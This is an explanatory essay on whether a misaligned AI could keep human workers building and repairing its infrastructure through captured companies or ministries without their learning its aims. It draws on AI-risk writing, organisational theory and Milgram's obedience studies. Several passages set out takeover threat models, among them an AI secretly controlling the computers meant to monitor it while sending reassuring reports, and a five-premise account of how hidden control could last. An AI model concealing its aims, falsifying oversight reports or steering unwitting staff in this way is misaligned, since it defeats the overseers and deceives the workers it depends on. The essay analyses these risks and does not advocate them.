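# Could a misaligned AI direct human workers through ordinary institutions without their knowing its aims?

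## What is the argument, and what must be true for it to work?

A misaligned AI pursues goals that its makers and users did not intend and would reject. One built with present technology would depend on human workers, who make, guard and repair nearly all of the chips, data centres and power systems it needs. If those workers learned that they were serving a hostile AI, they could stop working, and the AI would soon be unable to run.

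Some optimists about AI risk take comfort from an AI's need for human workers, but pessimists answer that the workers might never find out what the AI is aiming for. Staff in a company or a ministry mostly carry out orders from above without asking what each one is for. Pessimists argue that an AI that controlled the management, the payroll or a government office could therefore get its power lines repaired and its factories built by people who thought they were doing an ordinary job. Such an organisation is a captured institution, meaning a company or public body in which someone other than the people its staff believe to be in charge controls the orders or the payments. The captor could be a human, but in this argument it is an AI with hidden aims, which are goals behind an order that the people carrying it out do not know and would object to if they did.

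The argument assumes that an AI has misaligned aims. Whether AI systems would develop such aims is a separate dispute, and evidence about how workers respond to orders can't settle it.

### Why an AI would need workers

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, describes AI without this dependence in *Self-sufficient AI*, a January 2026 post in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence. She asks whether AI systems could go on copying themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. Self-sufficient AI could, because it would maintain and expand its own hardware, power and supply chains without human work. To keep running, it would have to repair and eventually replace the power stations, the chips and the buildings that house them. To grow, it would have to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and construct new buildings and power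 sources for the chips.

Intelligence alone would not let an AI do without human workers. Cotra points out that an AI might be able to run a power station and still need people, because they had kept running the power stations themselves and nobody had built the robots to replace them. In a later 2026 post in Planned Obsolescence, she observes that removing the people from any major sector of the economy would still eliminate 100% of its output. Farms have far more machinery than they did a thousand years ago, but all of it would sit idle without farm workers.

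Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has long covered robots and self-driving cars, disagree about how long AI will depend on humans in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a 2026 conversation in the magazine Asterisk. Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within 10 years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10 or 20% chance that it never arrives.

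Lee and Cotra differ mainly about robots. Six years before the conversation, Lee saw lunch-delivery robots at George Mason University and wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The robots worked but are still not everywhere, and Lee suspects that repairs, human upkeep and thin margins are to blame. He expects worse trouble with humanoid robots, because a machine whose elbow motor wears out after a week can't replace a human body that lasts for decades, and no robot hand yet matches a human one. Cotra thinks that poor control software holds today's robots back more than poor bodies do, so better AI would make the existing bodies useful. She also expects companies to automate chip production as fast as they can, because there is so much money in it.

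Neither forecast is much more than informed judgement, and Lee calls his own a strong intuition. For the last stage, Damon Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, used the US government's tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others to calculate how fast an economy could grow if machines did all the labour. He found that physical output could double roughly every year. Reaching that rate would take longer, because electricity generation would need about four years for its first doubling, though robot production could go from almost nothing to tens of millions of units within a few years. Lee allows 10 to 20 years to go from a good prototype to hundreds of millions of robots, so Binder's figures, if they are correct, shorten that part of his timetable. They don't affect the earlier part, because the calculation starts when AI can do any work a person can,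 and Binder does not claim to know whether that will happen in 2030 or 2050.

For the argument about hidden aims, the number of people needed matters at least as much as the date. Cotra guessed that keeping today's AI going takes tens of millions of people, and Lee did not dispute it. They disagreed about a later stage, when robots do most of the physical work and people fill the gaps. Cotra suggested that about a thousand unskilled people might then be enough, wearing head cameras and earpieces through which the AI told them what to do. Lee accepted this scenario but thought it would take tens of millions of people, though he later said he did not know whether it was millions or hundreds of millions. He argued that the remaining jobs would be scattered. Even if a robot does 99% of a task, somebody has to be there for the other 1%, so if a material comes from a mine in Chile, somebody has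 to be at that mine.

Lee also did not think that human beings would "put up with" being steered by earpiece, and he hoped they would not. Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, imagines nearly the same worker but takes it for granted that the pay would bring people in. He told Luisa Rodriguez in a September 2025 interview that a superintelligent AI would begin by using the human economy. Millions of people would take paid work in special economic zones, and the AI would coach complete beginners through construction jobs by looking through their phones. Neither Lee nor Kokotajlo offers evidence about how people behave when an AI directs their work.

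The workers in both scenarios know that a machine is directing them. If the AI acted through a captured institution, workers could mistake the same instructions for an ordinary employer's and would have nothing unusual to tolerate.

Cotra wants to track how many people an AI would need because, once that number falls to thousands or hundreds, a few coerced workers or willing defectors could be enough to sustain it. Nobody can secretly threaten or recruit tens of millions of workers across every continent, but employers and governments direct workforces of that size every day. So captured institutions matter most to the pessimist case if Lee is right about an AI needing tens of millions of people. If he is also right about the date, the capture might have to go undetected for half a century.

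The need for skilled workers is a further difficulty. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished, leaving the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the plants, because so much of what the workers knew was never written down. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on that knowledge because automating those jobs is profitable, and that a sufficiently capable AI could work out the rest by trial and error. Until one of those things happens, an AI would need the specialists, who are hard to replace and presumably understand their own plant well enough to notice when an instruction makes no sense.

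### Dependence on labour as a check on power

Lee made the optimist claim three years before he debated Cotra. In *The AI safety debate is focusing on the wrong threats*, published in his newsletter Understanding AI in May 2023, he argued that AI "needs us more than we need it". If everyone at Google, Amazon, AT&T and Verizon died, the internet would soon stop working, and so would any superintelligent AI that relied on it.

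On this view, intelligence does not give its possessor control over other people's labour. Lee's example is Leo Szilard, the physicist who saw in 1939 that an atomic bomb was possible. Szilard could not build one by himself. It took the Manhattan Project, with tens of thousands of staff and billions of dollars, and President Truman made the decision about using the first bombs. An AI with a brilliant plan would be in Szilard's position. Lee wrote that it would need co-conspirators who would help for months or years and hide it from their friends and families, and he found it hard to imagine how a machine could inspire such loyalty in many people.

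In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) treat the same dependence as a general feature of politics. They argue that economies and states serve people tolerably well both because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and because these systems cannot run without human labour and thought. The second reason is easy to overlook because it has held in every society so far. States need people to work, to pay taxes (mostly without being forced to) and to fight. Even a totalitarian state has to staff its security services with people, who can question or refuse orders.

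The AI company Anthropic relies on the same idea in its January 2026 document on how its Claude models should behave. People who tried to seize power illegitimately have always needed soldiers to follow orders, officials to implement policies and citizens to comply. When enough of them refuse, the attempt fails. Anthropic wants Claude to see itself as one of the "many hands" that such attempts need, and to refuse as a conscientious soldier or employee would.

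By the same reasoning, optimists object that a misaligned AI could not keep its workforce once people realised it was misaligned. Engineers would leave the data centre, utilities would cut off its power, and the AI could not keep running without them.

But the objection works only if people can recognize that what they are asked to do is wrong. Anthropic describes the check as people refusing to go along with "clearly illegitimate actions", so it depends on the illegitimacy being clear to them. A soldier told to fire on a peaceful crowd can see what he is being asked to do, but a technician told to replace a broken transformer sees only a repair, even if it serves a misaligned AI's aims. Lee's objection that the AI would need co-conspirators has the same weakness, because conspirators know the plan by definition. If the AI can use ordinary employees instead, it doesn't need the loyalty that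 Lee finds so hard to imagine.

Kulveit and colleagues are also pessimistic, but for a different reason. They expect the check to weaken because AI will replace the workers, soldiers and officials whose cooperation used to matter, and their argument doesn't require an AI that plots. Binder makes a similar point about states that no longer need their citizens as taxpayers or soldiers. In the captured-institution argument, the workers are still in their jobs and indispensable, and they could stop the AI's plan, but they don't because they don't know there is a reason to.

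### The pessimist reply

Holden Karnofsky made this reply in 2022 in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on his blog Cold Takes. He supposes that "for some weird reason" people keep building AI systems that coordinate to overthrow humanity, and considers whether those systems could succeed. He assumes that there are a great many of them and that each has roughly the abilities of a capable person working remotely, but he does not assume superhuman intelligence.

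Karnofsky concedes the optimist's main point, that if it became obvious to everyone that the AI systems were hostile, people could attack or shut down the few places where most of the servers stand. But he argues that it need not become obvious. The AI could appear to the company that owned the servers to be working hard on the company's business. People could officially own the property that served the AI's purposes, and those who helped it might be "unwitting, or allied". He expects some warning signs but doubts that they would be enough, since civil wars and revolutions also have warning signs and still break out quickly.

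He describes all this as speculative and gives the unwitting helpers little more than a parenthesis. He doesn't explain why they would stay unwitting, what they would be told, or what would happen when one of them grew curious, and the case against Lee depends on those answers.

Carl Shulman, a researcher who has long studied the risks of advanced AI, took the argument further in a 2023 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*. In his central case, AI systems have secretly gained control of the computers that were supposed to monitor them. The reports are good, and everything "seems to be working well". Governments and companies believe they have solved the safety problem and are curing disease and expanding industry, so they keep building chip plants, computers and robots. Giant server farms are few and easy to find, so a hostile AI has a reason to stay unobtrusive and let people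 supply whatever it needs.

This version is stronger than Karnofsky's because it involves so little pretence on the site. The factories are real and their products work. Nobody there receives a strange order, and the managers who give the orders may be sincere, having been misled by the same reports as everyone else. The workers are also building the automated industry that will one day make them unnecessary.

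Binder, who is not writing about hostile AI, expects the arrival of human-level AI to set off an investment boom in robots and automated factories, and thinks it plausible that more people would move into factory work while the boom lasted. If he is right, a surge in hiring to build robots would happen even if the AI were well-behaved, so the surge could not serve as evidence that the AI was misaligned.

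Patel asked whether the AI's reliance on complicated global supply chains would make it easy to disrupt. Shulman said this reliance was "a little good" if the AI systems stay hidden, and more of a constraint if they reveal their intentions early. He thought the main protection was that the supply chain has so few key points, which gives governments an opportunity to regulate AI development before any of this begins.

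But Shulman also told Patel that as long as people still control the training process, a conspiring AI has to perform well wherever they check its work, including when they ask it for plans to suppress an AI rebellion. No human revolutionary ever faced that constraint, and he thinks it makes the AI's position "wildly harder". At the time of the interview, he put the chance of a forcible AI takeover at one in four or one in five.

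### The five premises

Karnofsky and Shulman leave most of the organisational detail unstated. Spelled out, the argument needs five things to be true.

1. The AI controls the source of the orders.
2. The orders look ordinary.
3. Workers comply without knowing the purpose.
4. Nobody who notices something wrong gets a hearing.
5. All of this lasts until the AI is self-sufficient.

An AI might not have to break in to control the source of orders, because a company's board could give it that authority. Cold Takes describes companies giving AI systems a part in high-level decisions because it is profitable. But an AI with a part in decisions doesn't control them if a manager reads its draft orders and can reject them, at least until reading them becomes a formality. Shulman's version works even when the manager is attentive, because an AI that controls what the manager knows can leave a human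 to sign the orders.

A misaligned AI can easily give orders that look ordinary as long as it needs the same things as everyone else. A growing AI needs electricity, chips, buildings and machine tools, and so does any growing economy. The overlap cannot be complete, because then the AI's aims would be harmless. At some point its orders must start to serve the AI at people's expense, and the argument depends partly on how easily an electrician or an accounts clerk could notice when that happens.

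Lee and the pessimists disagree about the compliance premise. It requires only that people keep doing their jobs. They don't have to be persuaded of anything or feel any loyalty to a machine.

The pessimist's argument can hold even if many workers notice something odd, and in a workforce of tens of millions somebody will. It requires that their reports go to people who ignore them or cannot act on them, or up a chain of command that ends with the AI itself. The chance that at least one report reaches someone able and willing to act on it grows with the number of people involved and with every year that passes.

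Counting from now, an AI would need people for perhaps ten years if Cotra is right and several decades if Lee is, though the capture itself would presumably start later. Shulman mentions that an AI might not wait that long, because a newer model might replace it or somebody might uncover it in the meantime. An AI that moved early for these reasons would reveal itself while it still needed people, which is what the optimists are counting on.

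The premise about duration is also a little too strict. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra notes that AI systems might take over and keep firm control while still relying on people for important physical tasks. Secrecy would then have to last only until the AI could compel people openly. After that, whether workers knew its aims would matter less than whether they dared to resist. She also expects a period when robots do most of the work and nobody can tell how hard it would be to replace the remaining people.

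The argument works only if all five premises are true, which counts against it. If each had an 80% chance of being true and they were independent, the chance of all five being true would be about one in three. But the premises tend to be true or false together, because when orders look ordinary, people are more likely to comply and less likely to notice anything wrong. Multiplying the probabilities as if the premises were independent therefore makes the argument look weaker than it is.

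How a premise fails also matters. If one crew refuses an order, that delays the AI at one site, and another contractor may do the job the following week. A public exposure, by contrast, changes what workers everywhere know and could bring down all the captured institutions at once. The optimist needs only one such exposure, provided that it comes in time and people believe it.

### What the workers know

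The word "unwitting" covers people in quite different positions. Take a technician who repairs the cooling system at a data centre.

A worker may not know that an AI is in charge. Her work orders carry a regional manager's name, her pay arrives every month, and as far as she can tell, she works for the company on her badge. This is the purest case of a captured institution. Lee's question about what people would put up with doesn't apply to her, because she doesn't know she is working for an AI.

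A worker may know that an AI gives her orders but not know its aims. Lee's worker with the earpiece and Kokotajlo's beginner with the phone are both in this position. She has an AI supervisor, a system that instructs or evaluates workers in place of a human manager, and she assumes that it answers to the company's owners. Whether she obeys it depends on how people treat AI supervisors in general, which researchers can study without a misaligned AI.

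The worker may also suspect the AI's aims and comply anyway. She may have a mortgage to pay, think the rumours are exaggerated, or reason that fixing one cooling pump makes no difference and that somebody else would fix it if she refused. Ignorance no longer explains what she does, and the relevant evidence includes the obedience experiments that psychologists have run since the 1960s. Her compliance falls outside the premise that workers do not know the purpose, but the pessimist can still appeal to it if that premise fails.

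A worker could learn that an AI is giving her orders without learning what the orders are for. When optimists such as Lee object that people would stop work once they knew, they tend to treat these two discoveries as one. If AI supervisors were rare, the first discovery might be alarming enough to lead straight to the second. But if they were common, a technician who learned that her regional manager was an AI might just go back to work.

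## Why do employees follow orders without knowing what they are for?

Sociologists, managers and economists have tried for about a century to explain why employees carry out tasks without knowing what they are for. None of the writers below had AI in mind, but the pessimist argument depends on their explanations.

These explanations cover orders that look harmless. In Stanley Milgram's experiments, volunteers also obeyed orders that looked harmful, giving what they believed were painful electric shocks.

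### Authority that belongs to the office

In *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization* (1922), the German sociologist Max Weber defined obedience as acting on a command because of a formal obligation to do so, whatever one thinks of its content. He reserved the word "discipline" for prompt, automatic obedience that comes from habit.

Max Weber thought that people accept authority as legitimate on one of three grounds. Under traditional authority, they are loyal to a chief whose position custom has made sacred. Under charismatic authority, they trust a leader's exceptional personal qualities. Under legal authority, which is typical of modern companies and ministries, they believe that the rules are valid and give certain people the right to issue commands. Weber wrote that staff under legal authority owe obedience to the impersonal system of rules, not to the person in charge. They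 owe it only within the limits of that person's office, so a regional manager can send a technician to another site but can't tell her how to vote.

This matters for a captured institution because people can obey an office without knowing anything about who holds it. A prophet's disciples would notice if someone replaced him, but the technician may never have met her regional manager and would follow the next one's work orders in the same way. Weber's essay "Bureaucracy", reprinted in *The Anthropology of the State*, draws nearly the same conclusion, that the apparatus, because it is impersonal, is "easily made to work for anybody" who can gain control of it. An enemy who occupies a country needs to change only the top officials, and the others carry on. Weber's other example is Otto von Bismarck, the German chancellor, who spent years making his fellow ministers dependent on him. After he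 resigned, he was surprised that they went on running their offices as if nothing much had happened.

The same essay challenges the optimists' argument that an AI which can't do without its workers is at their mercy. Weber denied that being indispensable makes a group powerful. If it did, he wrote, slaves would have held power in every economy that ran on slave labour. He described the ordinary official as a small cog who can neither start the machine nor stop it. His point about slaves is weaker against the optimists than it looks, since slaves knew whom they served and force kept them at work. An AI that relied on secrecy might have no force to use if the secret came out.

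The example of the occupied country doesn't quite fit the pessimist case either, because officials under an occupation know who has taken over. Weber thought they keep working because everyone, including the enemy, has a vital interest in keeping the administration running. If he was right, some staff would stay at their posts even after they learned that their institution had been captured, which is more than the pessimist case requires. But he offered this as a general observation, without discussing any particular occupation, and officials may also obey because they fear the occupier's army.

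Weber's account of legality gives the optimist more support. An AI that took over a manager's account by fraud would have no right under the rules to give orders, so staff who learned of the fraud would lose their reason to obey. Until then, they would obey as if the orders came from the real manager. But if the company's board had given the AI the manager's powers, its orders would be valid under the company's own rules, and a technician who discovered that her manager was an AI would still be formally obliged to follow them.

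Weber was describing an ideal type, a deliberately simplified model, and he warned that pure cases are rare. The model was so simple and catchy that it became a stereotype, according to *Weberian Bureaucracy* (2021), an encyclopedia article on its reception. Weber himself did not see officials as neutral instruments. The commentary *Max Weber: On bureaucracy* points out that he attacked the Prussian bureaucracy's claim to stand above politics and insisted that every bureaucracy has interests of its own. A captor at the top would therefore inherit staff who already had interests of their own.

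### The zone of indifference

Chester Barnard was president of the telephone company New Jersey Bell from 1927 to 1948. In *The Functions of the Executive* (1938), he looked at authority from the side of the person who receives the order. An order has authority, in his view, only if that person accepts it, and she will accept it only if four conditions hold at once:

1. She understands the order.
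2. She believes, when she decides, that it is not inconsistent with the organisation's purpose.
3. She believes, when she decides, that it is compatible with her personal interest as a whole.
4. She is mentally and physically able to carry it out.

People don't go through this list for every order. Barnard thought that each person has a zone of indifference, a range of orders that are "acceptable without conscious questioning of their authority". The more the rewards of a job exceed its burdens, the wider this zone is, so an AI that controlled the payroll would have some control over the zone's width.

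Barnard also noticed that people treat messages from a higher position as authoritative, largely regardless of how able the person holding it is. If that person is also outstandingly able, subordinates will accept orders far outside the range they would normally accept without question. A capable AI that had run a company well for several years might earn that kind of trust, even if its staff thought they were trusting a human executive.

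By Barnard's account, workers reject an order if they believe at the time that it conflicts with the organisation's purpose. Orders that serve hidden aims may well conflict with that purpose, but a worker can still accept them if she doesn't see the conflict. Repairing a pump at a data centre, for example, doesn't conflict with any purpose she is likely to have in mind.

The condition would matter more if a hospital's electrician were told to connect the emergency generator to a server hall next door. It gives more protection when the organisation's purpose is more definite. Hospital staff know what a hospital is for and can compare an order with that purpose. Staff at a general contractor, which builds whatever its clients pay for, have much less to compare an order with.

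Barnard thought obedience was unreliable, remarking that authority fails so often that people take violations as a matter of course. Later in life, he also came to doubt that authority was the right thing to emphasise. Walsh and Brady (2019), in *Chester Barnard revisited*, found from his later work and his private letters to F. A. Hayek and others that he focused less on authority and more on responsibility. Dubnick and Justice (2014), in *Barnard's Regret*, develop this idea by arguing that people go along with what an institution needs because they find it ethically acceptable, rather than out of self-interested indifference. If that describes employees better, they pay more attention to the morality of their orders than the word "indifference" suggests, but they can still judge an order only by what they know about it.

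### What an employer buys with a wage

Economists have a more exact version of the zone. *A Formal Theory of the Employment Relationship* (Simon, 1951) contrasts a sales contract, in which the buyer pays for one specified thing, with an employment contract, in which the worker takes a wage and lets the employer choose later from an agreed set of tasks. Simon, who built openly on Barnard's work, wanted to know when both parties would prefer employment and what limits they would put on the employer's authority.

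Suppose a contractor offers the technician $200 a day (the figures here are invented). The burden of a task is the smallest payment that would make up for the effort, risk and unpleasantness it involves for her. Another firm has offered her a job whose pay exceeds its burdens by $60 a day.

| Task | Burden to her | What is left of $200 |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect transformers | $100 | $100 |
| Replace cooling pumps | $120 | $80 |
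| Lay cable | $140 | $60 |
| Work on live equipment | $230 | –$30 |

She can safely agree to the first three tasks. Even if the contractor made her lay cable every day, she would have $60 left, as much as in the other job. In symbols, she accepts a set of tasks if *w* – *c*(*x*) ≥ *u* for every task *x* in the set, where *w* is the wage, *c*(*x*) the burden of the task and *u* what the other job would leave her. The contractor's reasons for choosing one task over another don't appear in the formula, and she doesn't need to know them, because she already knows that every task in the set is worth doing at that wage.

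The contractor gains from this arrangement too. Suppose it is equally likely to need each of the three tasks on a given day, and that the right task is worth $450 to it and a wrong one $150. If it bought only inspections, it would have to pay her at least $160 a day for work worth $250 on average, a gain of at most $90. As her employer, it pays $200 and always gets the right task, so it gains $250. She gains as well, because she has $80 left on an average day. Simon reasons that employment makes sense when the employer doesn't yet know which task it will need and the worker doesn't much mind which one she gets.

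Working on live equipment is outside the set. It would leave her worse off than staying at home, so she would refuse it, resign, or ask for at least $90 more. The pessimist's argument therefore works only if the AI's orders stay inside the sets that workers have already agreed to, or if the AI pays extra for orders outside them.

The weak point is that the table lists the burden as she understands it. If she knew that a pump kept a hostile AI running, she might refuse to replace it even for $1,000, and the order would be far outside the set. Since she doesn't know, she puts the burden at $120 and replaces the pump. Simon's formula shows that a worker can rationally agree to follow orders without hearing the reasons for them, but it doesn't protect her from an employer who conceals what a task really involves.

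Once she has the job, the set of tasks she will accept grows, because leaving would cost her something. If resigning and finding other work would cost her the equivalent of $50 a day, she would put up with tasks whose burden was as high as $190. *Disobedience and Authority* (Marino, Matsusaka and Zabojnik, 2006) builds a theory of authority on costs of this kind. In its basic model, a manager can enforce an order only by threatening dismissal. The threat is weak if the worker doesn't mind looking for another job or if replacing her would be expensive for the firm. The manager then has to leave decisions to the worker, even when she has no better information. A dean, for example, can set standards for teaching but can do little if tenured professors apply them half-heartedly.

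Marino and colleagues draw their evidence from a national survey of American organisations in 1996–97 and 2002. Firms gave workers more freedom in how they did their work when those workers were hard to replace and had good jobs open to them elsewhere. These are correlations, and employers might also trust such workers more because they know more. Still, the pattern is some evidence against the view that a misaligned AI could easily direct workers who don't know its aims. The staff an AI would find hardest to replace are the specialists in chip plants and power stations, and Marino and colleagues would expect a manager to have least control over them. If Binder is right that human-level AI would set off a hiring boom, other workers would also find it easier to leave.

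### What orders leave out

In Simon's model, the technician chooses whether to accept a task, but the model explains little about how well she does it. Real orders are always incomplete. "Replace the pump" doesn't tell her to mention the damp patch she noticed on the wall behind it or to order the gasket that will fail next.

Trade unions have long used this gap. In a work-to-rule, employees do exactly what the rules require, and the work slows down although nobody has disobeyed. Simon's 1991 essay *Organizations and Markets* mentions the airport delays that follow when unhappy air traffic controllers obey their rules to the letter. He argued that an organisation works well only if employees take the initiative and use their skill and knowledge to advance its objectives. They can't do that without some idea of what the objectives are.

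Officials who deal with the public have even more room for judgement. In *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), the political scientist Michael Lipsky argued that teachers, police officers and welfare workers make policy as well as carry it out. They have too many cases and too little time, so they develop routines and shortcuts, which become the policy for the people they deal with. Quillette's *Inevitable Clash of Politicians and Bureaucrats* (2019), a magazine commentary, goes further and argues that officials have to shape policy to achieve anything, and that those who want to go against its spirit can usually do so when they apply the rules, unless they are too blatant. On this view, an AI running a ministry would control what it announced but only part of what its offices did.

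In *Working, Shirking and Sabotage*, Brehm and Gates (1997) studied why American public employees put effort into a policy, avoid work, or actively undermine the policy. They combined formal models and computer simulations with surveys, observational studies and administrative records from federal, state and local government. They found that supervisors had little influence compared with the employees' own attitudes to the job and the norms they shared with colleagues. Most of the employees worked hard, mainly because they and the people around them cared about the work. In an earlier article, *When Supervision Fails to Induce Compliance*, Brehm and Gates (1994) had complained that most research on supervision pays too much attention to the supervisor and too little to the subordinate.

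An optimist can take this finding to mean that a misaligned AI that controls the management doesn't control what makes people work well, because their effort comes from their own commitment and from their colleagues. A pessimist can answer that the AI doesn't need to control it. If nurses and engineers work hard without close supervision, they will go on doing so under managers the AI controls for as long as they believe in the job. Middle managers would help the AI without meaning to, because those who sincerely believed in the official purpose would pass it on more convincingly than an AI could. *Teaching, Tasks, and Trust* (Brehm and Gates, 2008) studies how middle managers teach and support front-line staff in federal agencies, police departments and social service centres.

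Lipsky, Brehm and Gates studied public services, where good work is hard to measure. But an AI that depended on people would mostly need chips, electricity and buildings. An inspector can test whether a transformer works, so a technician has less room than a police officer to ignore the spirit of an order unnoticed. Their evidence is therefore a weaker argument against the capture of a construction firm than against the capture of a ministry.

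### What concealing the purpose would cost

Hiding an aim from staff would harm their work less than telling them nothing. *Breaking Monotony with Meaning* (2013), by Dana Chandler and Adam Kapelner, tested the value of a stated purpose in an experiment where about 2,500 workers on the online labour market Amazon Mechanical Turk did the same task, labelling medical images. The researchers told one group that they were marking tumour cells to help medical research. They gave the other two groups no reason, and told one of these that the labels would be thrown away.

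People who were told the work was for medical research were more likely to take the job than those given no reason, and they labelled more images, though not noticeably better. People who expected the researchers to discard their work labelled as many images as the group given no reason, but less carefully. So leaving out the purpose modestly reduced output, while making the work seem pointless reduced its quality.

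The tumour-cell group had only the employer's word for the purpose of the work, and a false story would presumably have motivated them equally well. But these were short online jobs whose workers never saw what happened to their labels, whereas an engineer who spends three years on a site sees what the building becomes.

The easier part of the pessimist's reply is that the AI gives its staff a plausible false purpose. The staff are motivated and use their initiative, and they meet Barnard's condition about purpose because they believe what they are told. In a case like Shulman's, where the factories are real, the stated purpose would be partly true.

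A false purpose also creates a problem for the AI, though, because staff who use their judgement will use it to serve the purpose they believe in. Suppose a company tells its engineers that a server hall will store hospital records, while the AI in charge wants the hall for something else. When their orders leave a choice open, the engineers will choose what suits hospital records. If an engineer makes 100 such choices a month, and 95 would be the same for either purpose, the AI can accept five choices that don't suit it or give five explicit orders, each of which gives the engineer an occasion to ask why. Good engineers make the problem worse, since they are the most likely to correct an instruction that looks like a mistake.

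How much concealment would hinder the AI therefore depends on how far its aims differ from the stated ones. It would hardly hinder the AI while the AI mainly wanted more chip plants and robots. If the AI still needed many skilled people once its aims diverged from theirs, it would have to accept worse work or explain more and more odd instructions.

An AI might not need its workers' judgement. Human managers give short orders partly because they have no time to write long ones, and they can watch only a few people at once. An AI could perhaps write instructions for every step and revise them as the work went on, as in Cotra's scenario of workers with head cameras and earpieces. Workers following such detailed instructions would have little need to know what the whole job is for.

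But detailed instructions can provoke resistance. The French sociologist Michel Crozier described a vicious circle in which people resist a bureaucracy that treats them as parts of a machine, and their resistance leads the organisation to rely on that system even more. In *Identity, Supervision, and Work Groups*, Akerlof and Kranton (2008) draw on workers' own accounts and on ethnographies to argue that many workers greatly resent supervision and respond with less effort or even sabotage. They cite a steel handler called Mike, who could not tell his foreman what he thought of him and put dents in the steel instead. Workers without strict monitoring don't simply do as management wishes either, because the group sets its own norm for how much to produce. Researchers have begun to test directly whether workers would feel the same resentment towards opaque orders from software.

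Step-by-step instructions also work only if the AI already knows the job better than the worker does. That may soon be true of laying cable, but it is less likely in a chip plant, where Lee thinks much of the essential knowledge was never written down. There the AI would have to rely on the specialists' judgement and give them a purpose to work towards. Marino and colleagues conclude that an employer that has to leave decisions to its staff should hire people whose preferences match the organisation's interests. For an AI with hidden aims, the nearest substitute would be people who believed in the official purpose, but they would also have the strongest reason to object if the plant's work stopped serving it.

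## How far do people obey harmful orders, and when do they refuse?

A technician who sees nothing wrong with an order has little reason to refuse it. Optimists expect her to refuse if she does see something wrong. Psychologists have been testing that expectation since 1961, when Stanley Milgram began his electric-shock experiments at Yale University.

### Milgram's experiment

Milgram published his first result in *Behavioral Study of Obedience* (1963). He recruited 40 men from around New Haven, including postal clerks, salesmen, engineers and labourers, for what he said was a study of memory and learning. Each received $4.50 for coming and could keep it whatever happened. Each man then drew lots with an accountant who posed as another volunteer, supposedly to decide who would be the teacher and who the learner. Both slips said "Teacher", so the recruit always got that role, and the accountant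 played the learner, as Milgram had trained him to do.

The experimenter strapped the learner into a chair in the next room. The teacher read out pairs of words, tested the learner on them, and pressed a switch after every wrong answer, moving up one switch each time. The 30 switches went from 15 volts to 450, with labels from "Slight Shock" to "Danger: Severe Shock". The learner received no shocks, but he pounded on the wall at 300 and 315 volts, and after that he stopped answering. The experimenter told the teacher to count silence as a wrong answer.

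When a teacher wanted to stop, the experimenter gave up to four replies in a fixed order, starting with "Please continue" and ending with "You have no other choice, you must go on". If the teacher still refused after the fourth, the session ended.

None of the 40 men stopped before 300 volts, and 26 went to 450. Milgram had described the set-up to 14 psychology students at Yale, who predicted on average that about 1% of people would go that far. Many of the men sweated, trembled or dug their fingernails into their flesh, and 14 of the 40 had fits of nervous laughter.

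In *The Perils of Obedience*, a later article for general readers, Milgram pointed out that the experimenter had almost none of the tools of an ordinary command structure. The experimenter could not take away anyone's income or offer a reward. A captured institution could do both, so in this respect the experiment understates the pressure on a worker.

### When the authority is distant or doubtful

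Milgram ran 23 versions of the experiment. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) pooled the 21 in which obeying meant going to 450 volts, and found that 43.6% of the 740 participants went that far. In the version researchers usually treat as the baseline, the teacher could hear the learner through the wall, demanding to leave at 150 volts and screaming by 285. The table compares this baseline with the versions most relevant to an authority the worker can't see or has reason to doubt.

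| Version | Went to 450 volts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline: experimenter in the room | 25 of 40 | 62.5% |
| Experimenter leaves and is available by telephone | 9 of 40 | 22.5% |
| Experimenter leaves recorded instructions | 15 of 40 | 37.5% |
| Experimenter puts another volunteer in charge | 11 of 20 | 55% |
| Another volunteer suggests the levels without authority | 4 of 20 | 20% |
| Two experimenters disagree | 4 of 20 | 20% |
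| Two other teachers refuse | 4 of 40 | 10% |
| Office in Bridgeport with no link to Yale | 19 of 40 | 47.5% |

In Milgram's experiments, obedience fell by almost two-thirds when the experimenter gave orders by telephone instead of in person. Milgram thought that people found it embarrassing to defy someone to his face, and the experimenter could often get a defiant volunteer to resume by coming back into the room. In his 1974 book *Obedience to Authority*, Milgram added that some volunteers on the telephone gave weaker shocks than instructed while assuring the experimenter that they were following instructions. An AI that sent its orders remotely could face the same evasion, unless a human foreman passed them on in person.

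In both versions with an ordinary person in charge, an actor posing as a volunteer gave the orders. Over half of the teachers obeyed him when the experimenter had given him that job, but only a fifth did when he began proposing higher shocks himself. The groups were small, and the experimenter had also left the choice of shock level open in the second version, so the actor's standing was not the only difference. Still, the pattern suggests that an ordinary person can gain authority from the person who appoints him. If so, an AI to which a company's board had given a manager's powers would be in a much better position to get workers to obey than one that simply started issuing instructions.

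Most people stopped when the experimenters disagreed. Milgram wrote that nobody gave a shock beyond the point where one experimenter said to continue and the other said to stop. The figure of four in 20 comes from a second part of the session, which Haslam and colleagues used because the first part ended at 150 volts. In a captured institution, the equivalent would be a regulator or a former chief executive telling staff to stop work while their managers told them to carry on. An AI that controlled every manager in a company would still not control those outsiders.

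Milgram repeated his experiment in a dingy office in Bridgeport, an industrial town, under the name of an unknown research firm. Nearly half of the volunteers still continued to the maximum shock, compared with 26 of 40 in the matching version at Yale. Haslam and colleagues analysed all the versions together and found eight features that reliably affected obedience, including the experimenter's legitimacy, consistency and distance, but not the prestige of the setting. A misaligned AI may not need to work through a famous institution, only one whose staff believe it is genuine.

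As Scientific American observed, small changes to the set-up could reverse what most people did, so these experiments are as much about disobedience as obedience.

### Later replications

Ethics committees would no longer approve Milgram's full procedure, so later researchers have stopped it early. Dominic Packer's 2008 meta-analysis of eight versions of the experiment, *Identifying Systematic Disobedience in Milgram's Obedience Experiments*, showed that people were most likely to refuse at 150 volts, when the learner first asked to be released. Refusal was not similarly linked to the learner's growing expressions of pain.

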